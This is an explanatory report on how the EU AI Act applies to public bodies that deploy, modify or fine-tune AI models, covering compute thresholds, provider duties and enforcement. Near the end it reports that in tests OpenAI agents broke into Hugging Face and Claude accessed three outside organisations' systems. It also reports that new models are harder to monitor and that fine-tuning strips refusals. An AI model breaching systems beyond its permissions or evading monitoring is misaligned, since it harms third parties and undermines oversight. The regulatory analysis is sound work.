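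Updating one AI system can also disrupt others that use its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use the score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but changes its scores, so the others may no longer work as they did when their providers tested them. A benefits office would have the same problem if it fed one model's summaries into another model's ranking. The Commission's draft would classify the combination as one high-risk system, but it doesn't settle who must reassess it after such an update.

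Schnurr recommends excluding routine updates from the definition of substantial modification, and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to one. Companies have an interest in this question, and the series in which the paper appeared received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

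### When staff find a new use

Staff can start using a general assistant for casework after their office has licensed it for letters and meeting notes. Schnurr describes a company where personnel staff still rank job candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. It isn't clear whether these uses change the assistant's purpose enough to make the company a provider.

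A low threshold could make thousands of ordinary offices providers of high-risk systems because of what a few employees do, while a high one could let an office use an assistant to shape its decisions for years without anyone having to assess it. A written instruction to rank claims with the assistant would be strong evidence of a new purpose, but a habit that managers tolerate is much harder to classify.

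AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make this harder still. An agent with access to an office's records might start sorting claims as one step in a larger task, even though no one decided to use it for that. Schnurr argues that the changed-purpose rule doesn't suit agents well. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### When the high-risk rules apply

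The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, policing, migration and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes the Act as partly in force, with full effect in 2028.

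Public bodies with older high-risk systems have more time to comply. A system that was on the market or in service before the rules began to apply is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. But if it is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. This extension covers only older systems, so a new kind of benefits system launched in January 2028 has to comply immediately.

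For products sold in many copies, the date that counts is when the first copy lawfully reached the EU market. So if a vendor first sold a system in November 2027 and hasn't changed its design, a welfare office could buy it in 2029 and use it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline.

Services on hosted models may lose this exemption sooner, because the host can retire a model, as AWS did with Claude Sonnet 4. If a host retires a model in 2028, an office that uses it will have to install another, which might count as a significant change to the design. Recital 177 treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", so the uncertainty about whether replacing a model is a substantial modification also makes it unclear when the exemption ends.

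### What a public body has to do

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. It must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

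Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess how a system with a listed purpose other than critical infrastructure would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the supervisory authority. Since the July amendments, they can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, must provide a questionnaire.

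Under Article 49, the provider must register a listed high-risk system in the EU database, and a public authority that uses the system must register that use. If the system isn't in the database, the authority may not use it. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, so an asylum seeker can't look up which system an authority uses on their file.

A public body that is also the provider has much more to do. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, show that the system is accurate and secure, and set up a quality management system. It must then complete a conformity assessment and sign a declaration. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so a benefits office would assess its own system.

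Combining the roles of provider and deployer weakens a safeguard. When an office buys a system, the vendor tests it and the office monitors how it performs, so each can notice the other's mistakes. An office that is both provider and deployer writes its own instructions and reports problems to itself. It can restore some of the separation by giving the two jobs to different teams, but both teams still answer to the same management.

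### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four invented cases.

| Case | System provider | Risk class | Main duties of the public body | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town buys a finished chatbot under the vendor's name for general questions | Vendor; the town is the deployer | Not high-risk | Support staff in learning about AI | Already applies |
| A city builds a chatbot on a hosted model, with search over its own pages, and puts its name on it | City, which is also the deployer | Not high-risk while it gives general information | Tell users that it is AI; mark generated text; support staff | Already applies |
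| A benefits office uses a general assistant to rank claims | Office, if the vendor clearly excluded such uses; otherwise probably the vendor. The office is the deployer either way | High-risk | Deployer's duties, rights assessment and registration; provider's duties too if it holds that role | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for an older, unchanged system |
| An asylum authority fine-tunes an open-weight model and builds a tool that flags inconsistencies in files | Authority, which is also the deployer | High-risk | Provider's and deployer's duties, rights assessment and non-public registration | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for an older, unchanged system |

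The asylum authority is a provider under Article 3(3), regardless of Article 25, because it built a system on a model and put it into service for its own use. It could avoid the high-risk class by limiting the tool to transcribing interviews, translating them and writing neutral summaries. Under the Commission's draft, the exception would no longer apply if the tool judged the applicant's credibility, linked their statements to the legal criteria or added anything they hadn't said.

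Language models sometimes mistakenly add invented details. Classification depends on the intended use, so the authority would probably keep its exception if this happened occasionally. But if its own tests showed that the fine-tuned model often invented details, the authority would struggle to justify describing the summaries as neutral.

### Who can fine a public body

National authorities supervise most public bodies under the Act. But the AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. If a town buys an assistant from the company that trained the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the town as the deployer.

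A company that breaches its duties as provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For public bodies, Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far fines apply. States have the same choice under EU data protection law, where Germany exempts its public authorities from fines and Ireland generally caps them at €1 million. Two asylum authorities in different member states could therefore make the same mistake with the same model and face very different penalties under the AI Act.

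States that rule out fines for public bodies still need effective penalties. Under the July amendments, these may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. An authority can also order a public body to correct a system or take it out of service, which may be a stronger deterrent than a fine that one part of the state pays to another.

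## When does fine-tuning make a government the provider of the model itself?

An asylum authority that builds a tool on a fine-tuned open-weight model is the provider of the tool, while the model's developer normally remains the provider of the model. But if the authority changes the model enough, it also becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which brings further duties and a different supervisor.

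Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a model's provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform those who build systems on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risks specific to the most advanced models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Only the European Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office, so a ministry could have to deal with the Commission about the model, if it became the model's provider, and with its national authority about the tool.

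### One third of the original training

Recital 97 of the Act says that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this happens or, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, who must then comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

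The guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as an indicative test. Under this test, a modifier becomes the model's provider if its own training takes more than a third as many operations as the original training.

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train the original model. If the modifier can't be expected to know that amount and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. For other models it is a third of 10²³, because the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose above 10²³.

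Like the draft on high-risk systems, these guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission may amend or withdraw them as technology and the market change. In May 2026, its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the July 2025 text, and no revision seems to have appeared since. Enforcement has begun. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so.

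### Working out the share

For some dense large language models (dense models use all their parameters for every token), the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations and working out the correction takes about four, which gives the 6.

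Take a dense model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose a government continues the training on 50 billion tokens of text in its own language. That adds

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations,

or 0.33% of the original. The government would have to do a hundred times as much to reach the line.

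The guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The last column of the table uses this method for one NVIDIA H100 chip, assuming, as the guidelines do, a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of original | Chip-hours |
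|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% | 404,000 |
| Further training on 50 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.33% | 1,350 |
| Lower fixed line, about 690 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10²² | 4.6% | 18,700 |
| One-third line, 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% | 135,000 |

With 64 chips, training on the 50 billion tokens would take less than a day, and training on the 5 trillion would take about three months. A state could afford that, but it would probably run out of text in its own language long before it reached 5 trillion tokens.

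When a team continues to train every weight of the same model, P cancels out, and the share is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original ones. Singapore's SEA-LION project continued the pretraining of its smaller model on 150 billion tokens. If an EU government did the same, this stage would exceed the one-third threshold only if the base model had originally been trained on fewer than 450 billion tokens. The language models that the guidelines use as examples, all of them small, were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion.

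The fixed lines are usually stricter than the one-third test, because most models in each class took more operations to train than the class's threshold. In the example, a government that can't estimate the original figure crosses the line after 690 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, so it has good reason to ask the developer for the figure before it starts fine-tuning. A government that knows the size of the model and its training text can make the estimate, so the fixed line doesn't apply to it.

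Under the guidelines, only some computing counts toward the threshold. For an ordinary model, it is the operations that directly update the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it also includes generating private synthetic training data, including samples the team discards. Evaluation and red-teaming never count, so a public body can test its model thoroughly without moving closer to the threshold. An estimate may be off by up to 30%, which hardly matters at 0.33% but could change the outcome for a model near the threshold.

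The guidelines don't specify whether to count successive modifications together. A ministry might train the same model on another trillion tokens every year and pass the 5 trillion in the fifth or sixth year. The test refers to the compute for "the modification", which could mean each year's run or all of them together.

### Whose modification, and on which market

The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model on their own behalf. If a developer fine-tunes its own model for a government, the result is, under the guidelines, a later stage of the same model, and the developer remains its provider. If the government hires another company to do the work, the government may be the provider, as it would be for a commissioned chatbot. When several institutions build a national model together, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

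Fine-tuning through a developer's own interface is harder to classify. The government chooses the data, but the changed weights stay on the developer's servers. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If so, a public body that rents a fine-tuned model would be less likely to count as the model's provider than one that downloads the weights and does the same training itself.

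A public body might also argue that it never placed its model on the market. An organisation can become the provider of an AI system by putting it into service for its own use, but it becomes the provider of a model only by placing the model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that models can fall under the Act even if they never leave the organisation. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if an organisation uses it internally for processes that affect people's rights in the EU, or that are essential for providing a service to others. An asylum authority's model would almost certainly meet the first condition.

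The authority could still argue that it hasn't made the model available, because the Act defines that as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free, and examining asylum claims is hardly commercial. The guidelines say their examples should be read in line with this definition but don't discuss public authorities, so only a court could settle the point.

### What a modifier has to do

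Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. A government that became a provider by training a foreign model on 5 trillion more tokens would describe that training in its technical documentation. Its copyright policy and its summary of training content would cover only those tokens. It wouldn't have to document the foreign developer's training on the first 15 trillion.

The government could avoid some of this work by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence and publishing the weights. It would then need only the copyright policy and the summary. The licence has to let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. If the foreign developer's licence imposes such a restriction on modified versions, the government can't remove it on its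 own.

The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If a modifier changes one of these models enough to cross the threshold, the guidelines presume that the new model has systemic risk too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It can try to avoid the classification by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. For these modifiers, the guidelines don't repeat that duties are limited to the modification. That limit would also be hard to apply, since an evaluation or a security measure has to cover the whole model.

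### When the developer has excluded the EU

A public body can also become a model's provider without any fine-tuning. If a developer first supplies its model outside the EU and someone else builds it into a system that is then put on the EU market or into service there, the guidelines treat the model as being on the EU market too. The developer is normally still its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other people's systems, the provider is whoever built the model into the system and brought it to the EU.

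A licence that granted no right to use or distribute the model in the EU, alone or as part of an AI system, would very probably be a sufficient exclusion. If a licence instead granted no rights to companies based in the EU but allowed people there to use products containing the model, a Canadian firm could still sell a chatbot built on it to a Spanish city, and the developer would probably remain the model's provider. A developer that only says on its website that it doesn't serve Europe, while anyone there can download the weights, falls somewhere between these two cases.

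Building a system on a model whose developer has excluded the EU can leave a public body much worse off than crossing the one-third line. Recital 109 limits the duties of those who modify a model, but a body that has only built the model into a system hasn't modified it, and the guidelines treat it as the provider of the model. It would apparently have to document training it didn't carry out and summarise data it has never seen, and it can't expect much help from the developer. It would probably also be breaking the licence. A public body should therefore check the licence for territorial limits before it downloads a model, even if it only plans to add a system prompt and a document search.

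The wording leaves a gap for commissioned services because it describes one party that both builds the model into a system and puts the system into service. If a contractor builds a chatbot on an excluded model and a city puts it into service under its own name, neither has done both. Since the city is the provider of the system, the Commission might well treat it as the provider of the model too.

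### Is compute the right measure?

The Commission chose this test because it expects training with that much compute to change the model noticeably, and authorities and later users may need to know about the change. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The original developer also can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training on the same text takes more operations in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for anyone modifying a large model.

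A compute test is also easy to apply, because a government can calculate its share before it buys any chip time. It can measure changes in the model's behaviour only after training. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning stays below the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

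However, compute is a poor guide to safety. In an experiment described earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on 1,600 examples. If those examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them took about a six-millionth of the operations needed to cross the threshold in the calculation above. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) objects that compute thresholds miss changes that need little compute, such as light fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and that developers can stop just below the threshold.

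A lower percentage wouldn't help much. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards the existing compute thresholds once one or more runs together exceed 15% of the original training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 15% is 2.25 trillion tokens, still 45 times the government's 50 billion. Adding runs together is the more useful part, because it would settle the question about yearly training that the guidelines leave open.

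The guidelines could still cover a small but dangerous change. The one-third threshold is only an indicative criterion for whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. A few hours of training that stripped the safeguards from a very advanced model might therefore make the modifier a provider. But the guidelines give no example of a modifier becoming a provider below that threshold, and the Commission's public answers present the one-third figure almost as the rule.

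If fine-tuning made the ministry the provider of an ordinary model, it would mainly have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the data it used. It wouldn't have to restore the lost refusals. Only Article 55 requires a provider to reduce risks, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The weakness of the compute test therefore matters most for modifications of the most advanced models.

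### Judging the kind of change instead

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model with systemic risk that someone fine-tunes on hate speech. The original developer didn't do this training and may not know about it, and a hateful chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Nobody therefore has to assess or reduce the new risk unless the person who fine-tuned the model becomes its provider. Hacker and Holweg conclude that at least some kinds of fine-tuning must make the modifier a provider, though they accept that only the Court of Justice can settle this. Under the one-third test, the maker of the hateful chatbot would almost certainly fall below the threshold for becoming a provider.

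They propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. They class system prompts, document search and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial ones. This approach fits the evidence that models can lose their refusals after fine-tuning better than a compute threshold alone does, but a public body would have to work out whether its own fine-tuning is minor before it knew which duties it had.

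Hacker and Holweg would also extend the Act's branding rule from high-risk systems to models. On their view, a company that offers its staff a version of GPT-4 under the company's own name becomes the provider of the model, but it could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". Many public services carry the government's name, so this rule could make public bodies the providers of models they haven't changed. The Commission's guidelines include no such rule, and under Article 3(3) a provider must have developed the model or had it developed. The branding argument therefore looks weak for a city that only puts its name on a chatbot.

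Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, object that sorting changes into substantial and insubstantial ones only moves the uncertainty to the word "substantial". They think the law first has to define the model being modified. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that few clearly define an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, while a system also includes an interface and everything else around the model.

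In the public layer, an adapter is part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and can't work alone, while system prompts and document collections are part of the system. A filter contains a model if it uses a trained classifier, but not if it only looks for forbidden words. A public body that adds only instructions and documents therefore never modifies the model, even if the documents make it less likely to refuse requests.

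Criminal liability can depend on this boundary. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added brought out the obscene output. But the proposed definitions only establish which part somebody changed, not how large a change to the model has to be before it creates a new one.

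The table applies the three approaches to changes that a public body might make.

| Change | European Commission | Hacker and Holweg | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or document search | Not a new model | Insubstantial | Changes the system |
| Adapter trained on a few thousand enquiries | Below the line | Depends on how much it adjusts the model | Changes the model |
| Small training run on human feedback | Below the line | Substantial | Changes the model |
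| Continued training on 5 trillion tokens (8-billion-parameter example) | At the line; more would cross it | Probably substantial | Changes the model |

Another option is to measure the change in behaviour directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. They offer compute and the amount of data as substitutes for these measurements. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the European Commission (2025) says the Centre's work on these models informed the guidelines. The guidelines adopted compute but leave open a later change of approach.

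A behavioural test would suit careful public bodies, which need to put the same questions to the base model and their own version anyway. It could count a ministry as a provider if a tiny adapter removed half the model's refusals, but not if a long training run only improved the grammar. However, someone would have to choose the questions and decide how much change makes a public body the provider. The results may also depend on chance, because the same fine-tuning can remove more refusals in one run than in another, so two ministries could follow the same procedure and only one would become a model provider.

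## What does the foreign developer still owe?

Few governments will train a foreign model for long enough to become its provider. The company that made the model usually keeps that role, along with the duties in Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. These duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties took effect. Poland's PLLuM is built on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that qualify for the later deadline, so the Polish team can't yet use the Act to demand documents about them.

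### Documents for those who build on a model

Under Article 53, the developer must give information to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system of their own. The information has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it suits
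- its acceptable use policy, licence and release date
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs
- the instructions and tools needed to build it into a system
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected them

The developer owes these documents to the provider of a system. A city that builds its own chatbot on a hosted model becomes a provider, which means extra work but also gives it the right to ask for them. A town that buys a finished chatbot has to rely on its vendor, which can request them. Britain's Government Digital Service probably has no such right, because GOV.UK Chat isn't offered in the EU.

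A developer can withhold trade secrets. But if it sends nothing useful, the city can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, and the office can then act against the developer.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' requests. This gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU, but the representative has no duty to help a city whose chatbot starts giving odd answers.

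### The most advanced models

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk extra duties, including testing the models with deliberate attacks, reducing risks that could spread across the EU, reporting serious incidents and protecting the computers that hold the models.

Most of this has little to do with whether a chatbot states a benefit rule correctly. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A wrong answer about a heating payment would hardly ever qualify, but stereotyped job advice might if it amounted to unlawful discrimination.

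The duties are brief and general, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright help all model developers comply with Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security covers Article 55. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation and commits signatories to answer justified requests for further information from those who build on their models, normally within 14 days. That deadline is probably the most useful part of the Code for a public body, since the Act doesn't set one.

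The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires the company to decide who is responsible for these risks internally. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the Commission, lists four responsibilities to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An outside authority can then ask which manager owned a risk.

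Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's page now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025), and Alibaba, DeepSeek and NVIDIA aren't on the list either. Several of the national models described earlier are therefore built on the work of companies that haven't promised to follow the Code.

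Those companies have the same legal duties but must show another way that they comply. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but the two companies the Commission has questioned most closely so far, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed.

### What an open licence removes

The open-source exemption also relieves the original developer of some duties, provided it publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use.

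| Developer's duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under a qualifying open licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for those who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
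| Testing for systemic risks, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

A ministry that downloads a qualifying model gains control over the weights but loses its right to the documents in Annex XII. It can measure much of what those documents would contain, such as the model's size, but for the training data it has only the public summary.

Many "open" models don't qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, a condition that disqualifies the model under the Commission's guidelines. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache licence, which has no such limit. A government choosing between two downloadable models may therefore be entitled to more information about the one with the more restrictive licence.

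### A new duty to help

A public body that must assess a high-risk system may need more than documentation about the model. Article 25 deals with this, and amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 made it stricter.

Article 25(2) applies when someone takes over as provider by rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying it or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The first provider already had to cooperate with the new one. The amended text specifies that, where relevant, this cooperation includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. A benefits office that puts its own name on a bought eligibility checker could therefore ask which kinds of claim the checker tends to get wrong and request access to test it.

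Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of components, which removes any doubt that the paragraph covers a company like OpenAI. An asylum authority that builds its own tool on someone else's model depends on this paragraph, because the tool has no earlier provider to help the authority under paragraph 2.

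The July amendments also added breaches of either paragraph to the list in Article 99(4), so they now carry the same maximum fines as breaches of a provider's other duties. But the same amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so neither duty applies to the listed uses before December 2027, and until then a public body gets this help only if it negotiates for it.

Paragraph 4 exempts free and open-source tools and components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. If the asylum authority downloads an open-weight Qwen model, the Act therefore requires a written agreement with Alibaba, which may not know about the download. The authority could argue that the public licence is the agreement, but that argument is weak because such licences usually include no promise of help.

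### Can a supplier forbid its way out?

Paragraph 2 doesn't apply if the first provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. So if a vendor clearly bans such uses and a benefits office still ranks claims with the vendor's general assistant, the office becomes the provider, and the vendor doesn't have to help it comply.

Paragraph 2 therefore has little effect on general assistants. If the vendor has banned high-risk uses, it owes no help. If it has marketed the assistant for almost anything, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat the assistant as high-risk from the start, so the vendor would remain its provider. The duty to help matters more for specialised products. If a company sells software for sorting incoming post without mentioning benefit decisions, and an office adapts it to rank claims, the company would have to help because it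 hasn't banned that use. A ban also doesn't remove this duty if the vendor's system was already high-risk and someone else only rebrands or modifies it.

Paragraph 4 has no such exception. In the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, the opt-out refers only to "this paragraph", meaning paragraph 2. On a plain reading, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement even if its terms forbid that use.

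A supplier could reply that this would defeat the purpose of the opt-out, since paragraph 4 would require much of the help that paragraph 2 excuses. It could also say that it never supplied the model for that system, because the public body used the model in breach of its terms. The reply is stronger for a finished assistant, which the opt-out was written for, than for a bare model, which paragraph 2 does not cover. For models, the plain reading seems better, though neither the Commission nor a court has settled the point.

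Winning that argument might not help a public body much. Paragraph 4 binds both sides, so a benefits office that launches a high-risk system without an agreement is itself in breach. The Act doesn't require a supplier to accept every customer, and a company that has forbidden a use can close the account. A public body should therefore treat a clear ban as a reason to choose another model.

The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that if suppliers find the duty to share information too vague or too heavy, they may stop offering their products for high-risk uses. Suppliers have an interest in raising this worry, but it is realistic because the Act already lets them opt out.

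### When a cloud company stands in between

Many public bodies get access to a model through a reseller such as Amazon's Bedrock. Schnurr points out that the provider of a high-risk system then has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer. Paragraph 4 refers to "the third party that supplies" a model, which could mean either the cloud company or the developer.

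If the paragraph means the reseller, the public body knows whom to ask, but the reseller didn't train the model and may know little about its failures beyond what the developer has published. If it means the developer, the company with the knowledge has to make an agreement with a customer it may never have heard of. The paragraph might also cover both, since the reseller supplies a service as well as access to the model. The duty would then work best if the developer promised the reseller the information that the reseller promises the public body.

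The new fines may not apply to every company in such a chain. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. A model's developer is a provider. A reseller that only hosts somebody else's model may be none of these, so it could perhaps break paragraph 4 without risking these fines.

Article 53 partly fills the gap by requiring the developer to give its documentation to those who build on the model, even if they have no contract with it. But the developer doesn't owe them technical access or help with an investigation. On Bedrock, Anthropic often can't see the conversations, so it couldn't reconstruct a bad answer unless the public body sent it the records.

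The chain can be longer. In one of Schnurr's examples, Microsoft's Copilot uses a model from OpenAI, and a third organisation builds a high-risk system on Copilot. Microsoft may not have full information about OpenAI's model to pass on. An AI agent can also call on a web service while it works, and the company behind that service may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, so nobody could have signed an agreement with it beforehand.

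### Two supervisors for one answer

When a public body builds a system on a company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the system. If a city's chatbot starts explaining how to evade the police after the city adds harmless documents to it, the national authority can examine the city's documents, instructions and filters, while the AI Office can examine the model. Neither has a specific duty to test the model together with the city's additions.

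Under the Act, if the system is high-risk, a national authority that can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This rule doesn't cover ordinary information chatbots. National authorities can also consult the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in 2026 to advise EU and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

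Article 25 complicates this division, because the Commission's exclusive powers over models cover the chapter on general-purpose models and Article 25 is outside that chapter. So if an American developer refused to make a written agreement with a Portuguese benefits office, the Portuguese authority would apparently have to pursue the developer, even though the AI Office knows that company far better.

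A government that develops its own model may be supervised by the AI Office instead of a national authority. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had exclusive power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The wording doesn't exclude public bodies, so a ministry that trained its own general-purpose model and built a benefits tool on it could answer to the Office for both. The Office would need the national authority's help to get the ministry's data. It is unclear whether a national exemption from fines would protect the ministry, because the new provision on the AI Office's fines refers to paragraphs 3 to 7 of Article 99, and the exemption for public bodies is in paragraph 8.

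### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026 with a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access to their models for evaluation and how the Commission conducts proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

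The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of them had not published the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a first request can get a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

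The Commission then focused on two sets of incidents from the summer. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could take a city's chatbot offline even if the city had done nothing wrong.

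Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In November the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

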